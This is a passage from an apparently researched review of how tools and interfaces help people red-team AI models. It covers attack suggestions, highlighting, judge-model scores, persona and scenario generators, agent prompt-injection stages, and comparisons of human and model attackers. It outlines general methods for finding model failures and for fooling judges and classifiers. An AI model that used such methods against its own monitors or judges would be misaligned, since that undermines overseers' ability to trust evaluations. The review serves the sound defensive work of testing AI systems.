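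There were twenty settings, and the researchers assigned workers to them at random and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. The settings varied in whether workers tried to beat a target model, what the assistant had learned from, and whether the assistant also suggested the answer. They also varied in how the program chose which question to offer:

- the question that the assistant considered most likely
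- the question about whose answer the target was least confident
- the question on which the target's answer had least in common with the expected one, which usually means that the target got it wrong

The table gives the results for an assistant trained on questions people wrote to fool earlier models. All these workers could see the target's answers and earned a bonus for beating the target.

| Suggestion offered | Median time per question | Validated error rate | Time per validated failure |
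|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s |
| Most likely question | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 2,458 s |
| Target least confident | 72.1 s | 5.20% | 1,776 s |
| Target wrong | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s |
| Most likely question, with answer | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s |
| Target least confident, with answer | 49.9 s | 7.80% | 854 s |
| Target wrong, with answer | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s |

The best setting reduced the time per validated failure from 81 minutes to 11. Even suggesting likely-sounding questions halved it. Choosing questions that the target got wrong halved it again, although workers took longer over each one. But choosing by low confidence was slightly faster (1,690 seconds against 1,922) when the assistant had been trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions and did not suggest answers.

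Likely-sounding questions are a poor starting point because they resemble the assistant's training questions, and the target was trained on the same collections. The worker then has to make the question difficult, whereas a question that the target already gets wrong may be difficult from the start.

Selecting the questions that the target gets wrong raises the share of real failures, even though the target also "fails" on questions that make no sense. For example, an assistant might write 1,000 questions, of which 800 are sound and 200 are nonsense. If the target gets 40 of the sound ones wrong and gives an unexpected answer to 180 of the nonsensical ones, real failures make up 4% of all the questions but 18% of the 220 selected. Most of the selected questions are still nonsense, but people are good at spotting nonsense and can sometimes repair it. Bartolo and colleagues expected something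 like this before they ran the trial, reasoning that a suggestion beyond the target's abilities would be better to edit than a well-formed easy one, whether or not it was correct.

Four of the twenty settings compare the effect of the suggestions with the effect of seeing the target's answers. In this comparison, the assistant was trained only on ordinary questions, and workers chose their own answers.

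| | No suggestions | Suggestions that the target gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can't see the target's answers | 0.63%, 11,537 s | 4.02%, 1,760 s |
| Workers see them and earn a bonus for beating the target | 1.86%, 4,863 s | 4.66%, 1,750 s |

(Each cell gives the validated error rate and the time per validated failure.)

Workers who got suggestions that the target failed on, but never saw its answers, did better than workers who saw its answers and wrote their questions alone. For workers with suggestions, live answers and a bonus made little difference, and the gap between 4.02% and 4.66% could easily be due to chance. An organiser who can offer only one feature should probably choose the suggestions.

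The workers' own contribution is less clear, because the error rates combine suggestions they accepted unchanged with ones they rewrote. Some of the gain must come from workers confirming failures that a program found, especially in the settings with suggested answers, which Bartolo and colleagues compare to a validation task. But workers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written some of the questions themselves.

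Finding failures faster also didn't always produce better training data. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on the questions from each setting. The model trained on questions from the fastest setting scored higher than the one trained on unaided attacks when tested on hard questions that people had written against a strong earlier model (30.3 against 26.9), but lower on a broad mix of other question sets (55.2 against 58.8). One possible reason is that the assistant, while making people seven times faster, led them to a narrower range of failures.

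### What highlighting adds

Highlighting has weaker support. In *Challenge AI's Mind* (2018), Fu, Xu and colleagues asked 112 crowdworkers to write sentences that a sentiment classifier would misjudge. Some started with an empty box and saw only the classifier's label and its probability. The others started with a sentence that the classifier had already got wrong. Besides the label and probability, they saw an explanation from LIME, which coloured each word green, red or yellow according to whether it pushed the label towards positive, negative or neutral.

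Workers with the extra help took 56.4 seconds per sentence, compared with 65.4 for the others, a barely statistically significant difference. The average success rate per worker was practically the same in the two groups (38.2% and 37.7%). When all the sentences are pooled, the helped group did better, with 108 successes out of 293 (37%) compared with 75 out of 262 (29%). But prolific workers can dominate a pooled figure, so the average per worker is more reliable.

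Fu and colleagues suggest that editing a sentence is quicker than writing one, and that workers may not have understood the colours. They always tested the colours and the starting sentence together, so the time saved could be due entirely to the starting sentence. One feature may also have helped people succeed while the other hindered them.

Different starting points may explain why this result differs from that of Bartolo and colleagues, even though both studies gave people something that the target had already got wrong. Bartolo's workers got a new question about the passage in front of them and could submit it as it was. Fu's workers got a randomly chosen old mistake to edit, and an edit can easily remove whatever had confused the classifier.

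One of Fu and colleagues' examples also shows that highlighting can lead to borderline results. A writer praises crowdsourcing as "excellent", sees the word turn green, and changes it to "effective". The classifier now labels the sentence neutral, and the example counts as a success. But "effective" is fainter praise than "excellent", so "neutral" is a defensible label. Highlighting draws attention to the words that carry the meaning, and changing those words often changes the correct label.

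People seem to edit the words that influence the target. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) analyses attacks from an earlier experiment and finds that people tended to replace words with high saliency. This may not be instinct, because the interface in that experiment displayed each word's saliency. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), which reports the experiment, found that people needed only a handful of tries, while algorithms might need thousands. This is at least consistent with the display having helped.

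You and Lowd built an interface for comparing highlighting with ranked substitutes directly. It has four modes:

- an algorithm attacks alone, and the person only rates the result
- the person rewrites the text and sees only the target's prediction
- the algorithm picks up to five key words and offers substitutes, from which the person chooses or types another
- the person edits freely while the interface highlights influential words and updates the highlighting after each change

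In one case, an algorithm changed "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" to "Pabst disconsolate Ribbon beer" in a positive film review, which made the target call the review negative. The algorithm had found a weak spot but chose a word that didn't fit. A person kept the location but wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which reads like English and fooled the target almost as thoroughly.

In a pilot with 532 adversarial examples, the only testers were the researchers, You and Lowd. With either kind of help, they succeeded about as often as the algorithms did, and without help they succeeded less often. Their texts got better ratings for grammar and plausibility than the algorithms' texts, but they rated their own work and knew what they hoped to find. They planned a study with about 54 other people, which had not started when they published. The pilot is a reason to run that study, but not to choose one feature over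 the other.

### Chat models and agents

These comparisons date from 2018 to 2022, and all the targets were classifiers or question-answering models. Redwood's classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its mistakes came from its limited ability. The 2026 human tests by Guo and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used modern chat models and agents, but they compared defences rather than interfaces. How well each feature would work on a current system is therefore partly guesswork.

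The features should transfer most directly to the monitors that companies put around chat models. A monitor that scores how dangerous a conversation is does much the same job as Redwood's classifier, and a tester who can see the score could use the same features on it.

A chat model has no single score to display. An interface could ask a judge model to rate each reply, but replies vary at random, so the rating may change even when the tester has changed nothing. If an edit raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, the interface would need about 430 replies to each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the improvement from successes and failures alone. For a jump from 10% to 50%, it would need only 17 replies to each version. An interface could reasonably collect that many in the background while the tester thinks, so a live score could reveal big improvements but not small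 ones. Fewer replies would be needed if the judge gave partial credit for near misses.

Highlighting is harder to transfer. Calculating highlights from gradients requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a commercial model don't have. Deleting words one at a time requires only outputs, but a 300-word prompt with 17 replies per version would take about 5,100 replies, so deleting whole sentences makes more sense. Another option is to calculate the highlights on a small stand-in model. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* used a light model for the live answers in its question-writing interface because it responded quickly. However, the highlights may then show the stand-in's weaknesses, which don't always carry over to other systems. Wallace's questions written against a neural network had little effect on a search program.

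Substituting single words will probably help less against chat models than it did against Redwood's classifier. Minor changes to a refused request never worked for Yu and colleagues' novices, even on GPT-3.5. For chat models, a closer equivalent to word substitution would be a list of alternative framings or possible next messages. Anthropic's 2022 interface had a similar but simpler feature that let workers choose between two replies at each turn.

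Suggesting attempts that the target already fails on seems the feature most likely to transfer. It requires only a program that writes attempts, the target's replies and some way to judge those replies. Suggestions go out of date as developers fix known jailbreaks, so an organiser should rerun stored attempts on the current version and offer testers the ones that still work or nearly work.

In tests of agents, the program that checks whether the unwanted action took place could also record how far an attack got, such as whether the agent opened the document with the planted instruction, mentioned the instruction, or started to carry it out. These stages would give testers something like a live score, and a saved run that reached a late stage would be a natural example to edit.

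When a judge model scores attempts, testers may learn to fool the judge, much as Redwood's contractors learned to write injuries that barely counted. Human reviewers should therefore check failures without seeing the judge's score, and testers should earn credit only for the failures those reviewers confirm.

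## How can tools help testers think of new scenarios?

Highlighting and live scores only help testers improve attempts they have already written. To write a first attempt, a tester needs a scenario, meaning a situation with a user, a goal and a context. Researchers have built tools that suggest tests, give each tester a different assignment, or rewrite a request as a particular person might phrase it.

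Testers liked these tools and used them to explore many topics. But none of the three main studies randomly assigned testers to work with or without a tool, so we don't know how many more failures testers find because of the tools. The best controlled evidence comes from the related job of breaking into computer networks with permission. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help nearly tripled the number of weaknesses each person found, though most of those who got furthest took the same route.

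### Gathering examples and forming hypotheses

In 2005 Pirolli and Card published an influential model of sensemaking, the process by which analysts turn a mass of information into an understanding. In the model, people move back and forth between a foraging loop, in which they gather information, and a sensemaking loop, in which they organise it, form an explanation and work out what to look for next.

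Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, apply this to testing. A tester probes the model for failures, uses them to revise their picture of how the model behaves, and then uses that picture to choose what to probe next. In one session, an expert was testing a classifier that labels text as positive or negative. It labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive. The expert guessed that it would misjudge any sentence that starts happily and ends badly. Another expert made a similar guess from a sentence about an employee who tries hard but is always late.

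The hypothesis is more useful than the sentence that prompted it, because it lets a tester write about jobs, holidays or exam results instead of only rewording the wedding sentence. Getting examples faster may therefore not help much by itself, since a tester with 500 suggested prompts and no hypothesis mostly has a lot to read. *Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993) makes the same point about searching for information in general.

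### A helper model and a map of topics

An earlier tool, AdaTest, mainly speeds up gathering tests. The user writes a few tests, and a helper model suggests more like them. The user throws out the invalid ones, marks the target model's answers as passes or failures, and sorts the tests into folders, which shape the next suggestions. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that AdaTest made people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs. But users still had to think of the first tests and topics themselves. They also couldn't tell the helper model what they wanted, or see what it treated as "similar".

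Rastogi and colleagues built AdaTest++ to fix these problems. It adds:

- a box in which the user can ask the helper for anything, such as sentences about friendship
- a tree of topics, always on screen, with the number of passes and failures in each
- a "not sure" label, which sends a test to a separate folder for later
- five fill-in-the-blank templates for requests to the helper

The templates are based on how six researchers, each with more than seven years' experience studying the social effects of algorithms, used an early version of the tool. They either started from something they knew about models or the subject, or tried to explain a failure and then tested the explanation. With one template, the tester asks for tests in a chosen style about a chosen subject. With another, the tester gives the helper a sentence with a gap to fill, which is useful for testing a hypothesis. With a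 third, the tester asks for a list of the types of test an area might contain, which is useful when they have run out of topics.

Six practitioners from a technology company then used the finished tool for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in a commercial sentiment classifier, starting with 13 topics. The others looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, starting with two sample failures. On average, each person saved about 24 failures, and together they created 26 distinct topics. The bot failed at simple arithmetic, made up restaurants, and answered that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round.

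The helper wrote most of the tests that exposed failures, about 80% for the classifier and 64% for the bot. In both tasks, 37% of the failures came directly from the templates.

The practitioners found a failure every 75 seconds, while Redwood's contractors needed 13 minutes with their tool, but the practitioners judged their own results and nobody validated them. They also used a generous standard, counting it as a failure when the bot answered "probably Radiohead" to a question about the best band. Their rate is within the range for the original AdaTest (0.6 to 2 failures a minute), but its users had an easier set-up, with a set topic and starting tests, so it is hard to say what the new features added.

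Sensemaking also went wrong in the sessions when two people who suspected that the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the sums it got right. Leaving out the passes makes the tree of topics misleading. If a tester tries 20 sums and saves only the 5 the bot gets wrong, the tree will show 5 failures and no passes, when the true failure rate is 25%. The interface could prevent this by saving every test automatically.

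Other testers had a hunch but couldn't turn it into a request. One tester exploring religion sensed "a goldmine in here somewhere" but didn't know how to phrase it. The templates are meant for this situation. Testers used them more in the second half of the session but rated them less useful than the other additions.

The "not sure" label was most useful for the bot, where testers applied it about six times each. One tester told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct but ignores the false statements in the question, and the instructions didn't cover such a case. A tester who can only choose "pass" or "fail" has to hide this gap in the instructions. A folder of unclear cases shows the organiser which parts of the definition of failure need work.

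### Giving each tester a different assignment

AdaTest++ leaves the choice of topic to the tester, which is a problem for an organiser who needs people to test every part of a policy. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a method from Google DeepMind in which a program writes new instructions for each conversation. It fills in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

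- the rule that the tester should make the model break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the tester picks before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations this way, averaging 16.4 turns. Testing took 1,614 hours, or just under 12 minutes per conversation, and judging took another 1,622. Two people judged each conversation, and a third joined in if their ratings were far apart.

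To see what the testers had covered, the researchers sorted these conversations and others from different sources into 20 themes. The table shows the share of each collection that fell into its three largest themes, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Collection | Three largest themes | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | gender bias; racism; medicine and wellness | 56% |
| Anthropic's 2022 exercise | help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% |
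| A 2023 contest at the DEF CON hacking conference | refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| Real conversations that users had flagged | advice; software and images; refusals | 55% |

STAR's assignments clearly steered testers, since the largest themes in their conversations match the instructions. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. The counts only partly support this, because the DEF CON contest had open instructions and its conversations were the most spread out. The exercises also used different models in different years, so the instructions may not explain the differences. STAR lets the organiser control which areas testers cover, but it doesn't obviously make them cover a wider range.

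Requests for advice and recommendations were the biggest theme in the flagged conversations, making up 30% of them, but they made up less than 2% of each of the three exercises. Some of this gap may reflect how people write rather than what they write about, and a flagged reply may be merely annoying. Still, parameters can only steer testers towards things somebody has already thought of, and complaints from real users are an obvious source of new values for them.

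Random assignment also reveals failures that depend on a combination of attributes, which testing each attribute separately would miss. In STAR, the target model was no more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any one race or gender than about the others. But it was more likely to produce them about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of women of colour.

STAR also compares members of the targeted group with outsiders, which the South Korean study of stereotyping did not do. Members carried out about half of the attacks and outsiders the rest. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to write more realistic attacks, because people often know the stereotypes about themselves best. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures don't measure how realistic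 the attacks were.

Matching made more difference to the judging. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 30%, but its tables put it at 38% or 39%.) The gap came mainly from hate speech. If an organiser can recruit only a few people from an affected group, this is some reason to ask them to judge conversations rather than attack the model.

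### Writing as somebody else

A persona is a short description of an imagined user. It can suggest a whole situation at once, including what the person wants, how they talk and why they are asking. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, built an interface around this idea at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University. It works as follows:

1. The tester describes a persona in their own words.
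2. The tester can add an emphasis, such as the persona's political beliefs or technical habits.
3. The tester picks some seed prompts from a list.
4. A program rewrites each seed as the persona might put it.
5. The tester edits the results, asks for suggestions, or goes back and changes the persona.

The researchers first tested the method without people, on six target models. An existing program, which varies prompts by type of risk and style of attack, succeeded 15.3% of the time. Adding personas of expert attackers, which a model generated to suit each prompt, raised this to 22.3%. Generated personas of ordinary users barely raised it (16.0%), but the resulting prompts had the fewest words in common.

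Deng and colleagues suggest that giving a persona details of a person's life makes its prompts more varied, while giving it a clear motive makes them more successful. That seems plausible, but the two kinds of persona differed in many ways, and nobody varied one trait at a time. Prompts that share few words may still expose the same weakness.

Eleven people who test AI systems at work then tried the method. They spent about 10 minutes changing prompts by hand, 10 minutes using a menu of risk categories and attack styles, and 30 minutes using personas. All of them were surprised by some of the prompts generated from their own personas. One tester had described a product designer, and the program turned this into a designer who resented spending time on accessibility and wanted help arguing against it. The tester had not thought of that scenario, and the attack worked.

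Participants who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successes (r = 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). Deng and colleagues infer that testers should spend their time refining prompts rather than writing more personas. This may be right, but the correlations could have arisen in other ways:

- Each edit is another chance to succeed. If every edit had the same 40% chance of working, someone who made nine edits would expect 3.6 successes and someone who made three would expect 1.2.
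- Success may affect what people do next. Testers who are getting somewhere have a reason to keep editing, while those who are stuck have a reason to start again with a new persona.
- Everyone had the same half hour, so time spent on personas was not available for editing.

With only eleven people, the estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.94, and for the second from −0.91 to −0.14. The researchers say they reported only the relationship that was robust in their data, a choice that tends to exaggerate effects in a small study. The participant who wrote the most personas is recorded as having no successes, yet elsewhere the paper describes the same person breaking the model after acting on a suggestion. In a sample this small, one wrong count could change either correlation noticeably.

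Any difference between the sessions could also come from their order rather than the tool. Everyone worked by hand first, then with categories and finally with personas. By the last session, they had practised for 20 minutes and picked up ideas from the menu, but may also have been getting tired. A fair test would give each tool to a different random group, or at least vary the order.

In the sessions, ten of the eleven participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually mentioning their hobbies and background. When they wrote in the third person, they described spies and other people with special skills, and were more willing to push towards harmful content. One explained that writing "I" felt too close. However, an invented expert may ask for things in ways that real users never would. One participant thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing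 a group, not like its members. Organisers could easily try having testers use the third person when looking for deliberate misuse and the first person when looking for problems in everyday use.

### How much to prescribe

Giving testers categories, rather than letting them explore freely, seems to help those who are new to a target. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), 18 people spent up to two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those who had a fixed list of language abilities to test gave it an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for making their testing more thorough. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of failures found, but people can usually tell whether a list reminded them of something.

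Giving testers categories can also stop them from looking elsewhere. The AdaTest++ users who started with 13 topics picked a topic and generated tests for it, without any open exploration. Those who started almost from scratch found their own topics when something surprised them. They also created more topics (an average of 5.6 each, against 3.3), though they had fewer to begin with and were testing a different kind of system.

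More specific instructions don't reliably raise the success rate either. In the simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area such as physical harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower area, and 17.3% when they also named a particular harm. The slight rise at the last step came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and threats to people's autonomy, the success rate fell at each step. The attackers were models, and people might respond differently to specific instructions. But one explanation, which should apply to people too, is that a very specific instruction can send testers straight to the harms that developers guard most heavily.

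STAR is a sensible compromise because it sets the rule but lets the tester choose the topic. Weidinger and colleagues warn that people can keep only a limited number of parameters in mind, and that rigid assignments may prevent specialists from using what they know. They recommend that specialists treat the parameters as starting points.

Testers can similarly either follow a suggestion as a script or use it to prompt their own ideas. Deng and colleagues favour the second approach. Their participants often took an idea from a suggestion without following it, and several said that suggestions helped when they kept returning to the same ideas. One read a suggestion about a persona's technical skill and thought instead of a professional in a hurry with nobody to help.

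Testers can use a suggestion as written if a program has already checked that the target model fails on it, as with the questions that helped Bartolo's crowdworkers most. An untested suggestion has to be interesting, and an odd one may be more useful than a sensible one.

### Does shared help make testers think alike?

If every tester consults the same tool, they may all end up with the same ideas, as has happened in other creative work. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar things to different people. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that programmers with and without AI help came up with about the same number of distinct approaches, but on algorithmic tasks those with help concentrated on a few of them. A measure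 of coverage that only counts categories would not detect this concentration.

The closest evidence on testing comes from Yu and colleagues' study of network break-ins. They paired 40 participants by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Experts checked the findings and removed duplicates.

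| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Distinct findings across the group | 104 | 62 |
| Distinct findings that the other group missed | 58 | 16 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

AI help clearly increased both each person's output and the group's coverage, but coverage grew less. Findings per person rose by a factor of 2.7, while the group's distinct findings rose by a factor of 1.7. With AI, an average of 2.9 people made each distinct finding, compared with 1.8 without it.

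Some of that repetition would have happened anyway, because people who find more weaknesses will more often find the same ones, particularly the easy ones, even if they work independently. A fairer comparison would hold the number of findings constant. About seven people with AI made as many findings as all twenty without it, but the paper doesn't report how many distinct findings a typical group of seven had between them.

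The routes people took are more direct evidence of convergence. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same web application. Two of the three who got in without AI went through a gateway device instead. Nobody with AI succeeded that way, and the only one who tried did so by telling the agent to. Since only three people got in without AI, the contrast could be due to chance. But of the 16 findings that only the unaided group made, the experts rated ten as high severity and one as critical.

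People could also redirect the agent. When one participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, the participant told it to look more widely, and it went on to reach the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. So when an agent runs out of ideas, there may still be more for the tester to find.

This evidence comes from one network and one AI system, and network weaknesses differ from those of a chat model. In the AdaTest++ study, users shared a helper yet created 27 topics with almost no overlap, which is a weak hint of the opposite. However, they were split between two different tasks, with only three people on each.

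An organiser should probably give testers AI help but take steps to keep their ideas from converging. Switching between models may not be enough, because *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that models from different providers tend to produce similar ideas. Random assignments like STAR's would make testers ask their helpers for different things. Testers could also write down their own ideas before seeing any suggestions, and a few could work without a helper throughout. Those few might need to be paid differently. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) points out that individuals gain from using the same tools that make a group's output more alike, so a tester paid per finding would have little reason to give up the helper.

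### Building a scenario

A tester can apply these ideas by building a scenario from a role, a goal, a context and a pressure. Suppose a museum's chat assistant can explain the refund policy, but only staff can approve refunds. Visitors qualify if they cancel at least 48 hours ahead. The tester wants to know whether the assistant will ever promise a refund it can't approve.

The obvious attempt is to ask for a refund. The assistant will probably recite the policy, and the tester learns very little. So the tester adds one element at a time:

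1. **Role.** The user is a teacher who has booked tickets for 30 pupils. This changes how the user writes and makes the request more sympathetic.
2. **Goal.** The teacher wants written confirmation that the museum will return the money. "Wants help with a booking" would be too vague, because no answer would clearly count as a failure.
3. **Context.** The coach company has just cancelled, the visit is tomorrow and the ticket office has closed. The 48-hour limit has passed, so the correct answer is now an unwelcome one.
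4. **Pressure.** The head teacher needs an answer in ten minutes, and a colleague says that the museum made an exception last year. The assistant can't check this.

Before starting, the tester decides how to judge the replies. A reply fails if it says that the museum has approved the refund or will approve it, and passes if it explains the policy and how to reach staff in the morning. A reply like "You should be fine" goes in the "not sure" folder, and the museum may want to clarify its rule.

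Suppose the assistant promises the refund. The tester may first think it gave in to the deadline. To guard against confirmation bias, the tester should look for evidence against this explanation by rerunning the scenario without the deadline pressure. If the assistant still promises a refund, the pressure wasn't needed to cause the mistake, and perhaps the assistant doesn't work out that tomorrow is less than 48 hours away. A version in which the visit is next month would test that. Each version needs several tries because replies vary at random.

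The same four elements can then serve as parameters. Four choices for each would give 256 scenarios (4 × 4 × 4 × 4). If testers try each scenario once, every type of pressure will appear in 64 attempts, enough to reveal a large difference between types. Getting reliable results for every combination would take far more attempts, since trying each one 20 times would mean 5,120. Some combinations will make no sense, such as a teacher who wants a refund on a lifetime membership for a class of pupils, and someone should remove these before testing begins.

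## When do people find more than programs do?

A program could run all 5,120 attempts at the museum scenario overnight, so an organiser has to decide which work is still worth giving to people. How well programs do compared with people can vary greatly by task. In the most careful comparison so far, a language model did much better than people at one task and failed almost completely at the reverse task.

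### Making truths look false and lies look true

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and a language model to fool a lie detector for text. The detector is a classifier trained on true stories that people remembered and false ones that other people made up from summaries. It labels about 78% of new stories correctly. The researchers preregistered their predictions and planned analysis.

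Each attacker got one story that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence, and had to rewrite it so that the label changed, while keeping the meaning, the grammar and roughly the length. Attackers had up to ten tries, and after each one they saw the new label and the classifier's confidence. The human attackers were crowdworkers, and the model, Meta's Llama 3.3, got the same instructions and feedback. After exclusions, Pfründer and colleagues analysed 501 attack sequences, 223 by people and 278 by the model.

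| Goal | People succeeded | Language model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make a lie look like the truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Both goals combined | 52.5% | 54.0% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it doesn't matter who does the testing.

Whether people did better than the model also depends on the measure. The classifier was right 48% of the time after people's rewrites and 46% after the model's. But the chance that it would rate a random true story as more truthful than a random false one fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after people's rewrites, and only to 0.77 after the model's. The model had made nearly all the stories look truthful, so the true ones still tended to rank above the false ones. People disrupted the ranking more because they made some stories look more truthful and others less.

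As the researchers predicted, people were better than the model at making truths look like lies. The researchers also expected people to need fewer tries overall, but people took an average of 4.45 tries to reach their best result, while the model took 3.04. Most of the difference came from making lies look true (4.21 tries for people, 2.39 for the model). The difference in tries for making truths look like lies could have been due to chance.

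### Why the model succeeded in only one direction

Pfründer and colleagues think that people have a sense of how lies sound that the model lacks, even if they can't put it into words. To test this, they measured how the rewrites changed features that psychologists associate with lying. According to one theory, descriptions of true memories contain more sensory and contextual detail than descriptions of invented ones, and fewer words about thinking and reasoning.

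People changed these features in opposite directions depending on the goal. Their score for remembered detail rose by 0.81 points when they wanted a lie to look true, and fell by 2.96 when they wanted a truth to look like a lie. The model raised the score for both goals, by 2.26 points for the first and 2.57 for the second. It also cut words about thinking for both goals, while people cut them for one and added them for the other.

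Any rewriting might make a story look more truthful, even without an instruction to deceive. To check this, the researchers asked the same model to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning lies. Paraphrasing made 35.4% of the lies look true on the first try, compared with 53.8% when the model was told the goal. Telling the model the goal therefore helped, but much of its success came from rewriting alone. Neither instruction worked on truths (0.8% and 0.0%).

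The classifier's design probably helped. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that it looks for signs of lying and labels a story true when it finds none. A thorough rewrite can remove many of these signs at once, even if the writer doesn't know what they are. Making a true story look false requires adding the right signs, which is harder to do by accident.

They also suggest that the model lacks a sense of how lies sound because developers train models to be honest and, in practice, treat honesty as getting facts right. This is plausible but untested. Comparing the same model before and after that training would be a good first test.

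The choice of attacker model probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers tried three open models and kept Llama because it did best overall. But on truths, Llama lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of only 9.6 percentage points, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 lowered it by 17.1. People lowered it by about 34, so they would still have done much better than Qwen. All three models worked without examples or extended reasoning, and a stronger model might do much better. The study also tested only one classifier, so people may have found its quirks rather than general signs of lying.

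### Who keeps the meaning?

The figures for people leave out 70 of their 293 rewrites (24%) because these drifted too far from the original story. Pfründer and colleagues asked 349 other people to rate, from 1 to 5, how realistically each version followed from a short summary of the events. The original stories averaged 3.56, the model's rewrites 3.66 and people's rewrites 3.15. The researchers then removed the lowest-rated human rewrites one at a time until there was no longer strong evidence that people's rewrites were rated differently from the originals. They removed none of the model's rewrites for low ratings, though they had already dropped 52 of its 330 sequences for containing a version that was too short.

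Removing the 70 makes sense for comparing how people and models write, but for an organiser, a rewrite that changes the story is a paid attempt that failed. Counting all 70 as failures lowers people's overall success rate from 52% to 40%, and counting the model's 52 short sequences as failures lowers its rate from 54% to 45%. The typical crowdworker spent 26 minutes on the task and earned £9 an hour, so each valid success took roughly 66 minutes and cost about £10.

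The main result holds even if all 70 exclusions were truths that people were trying to disguise as lies. People would still have succeeded at that task about 30% of the time, compared with 4% for the model.

People also had trouble keeping the meaning in the older word-replacement experiment in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, where crowdworkers tried to make a sentiment classifier misjudge film reviews. They succeeded with 48.8% of reviews, but independent readers found that only 58% of those successes still expressed the original opinion. For the four algorithms in the study, the figure was between 82% and 93%. Multiplying the two rates gives a valid success on about 28% of reviews for people, and on 33% to 92% for the algorithms. (Pfründer and colleagues describe this experiment as showing that human edits stayed valid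 more often, but its own figures for sentiment show the opposite.)

One reason may be that people replaced emotionally loaded words more often than the algorithms did, as *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* found.

People needed far fewer tries (an average of 10.9 per success, against about 140,000 for one algorithm), but they usually look slow when effort is measured in hours, because an automated query takes almost no time. The crowdworkers took an average of 111 minutes to attack four reviews, partly because they had to submit at least 15 versions of each.

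### What a challenge platform can and can't show

The largest comparison comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send attempts for them.

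An effort here means everything one person did on one challenge. Efforts that used automation solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for purely manual efforts. The paper reports that only 5.2% of users automated anything, but this seems to be the share of efforts, since 347 of roughly 6,600 efforts involved automation.

Users chose their own method, so the 22-point gap may have little to do with automation. People who write attack programs can code and probably know more about security. They are also committed enough to spend an evening on a puzzle, whereas someone who types three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure. Suppose half of the manual users are casual visitors who solve 20% of challenges, and the other half are committed and solve 75%. The manual average is then 47.5%. If only committed users write programs, automated efforts will succeed 75% of the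 time even if the programs don't help.

How Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. They had to infer it from users' behaviour, and they began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so their definition of automation was partly based on persistence.

Other biases make automation look less effective. People who solve a challenge by hand in five minutes have no reason to write a program, so people tend to automate when a challenge is harder or they are already stuck. This may be why efforts that mixed the two methods succeeded less often (63.1%) than fully automated ones (76.9%). Mulla and colleagues count the mixed efforts as automated, although a person may have found the solution by hand.

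Comparing the methods within each challenge controls for difficulty but not for differences between people. Automated efforts succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges, including one where the rates were 95% and 84%. On the challenge with the most users, automated efforts succeeded less often (27% against 33%). Many of these comparisons include only a handful of automated efforts.

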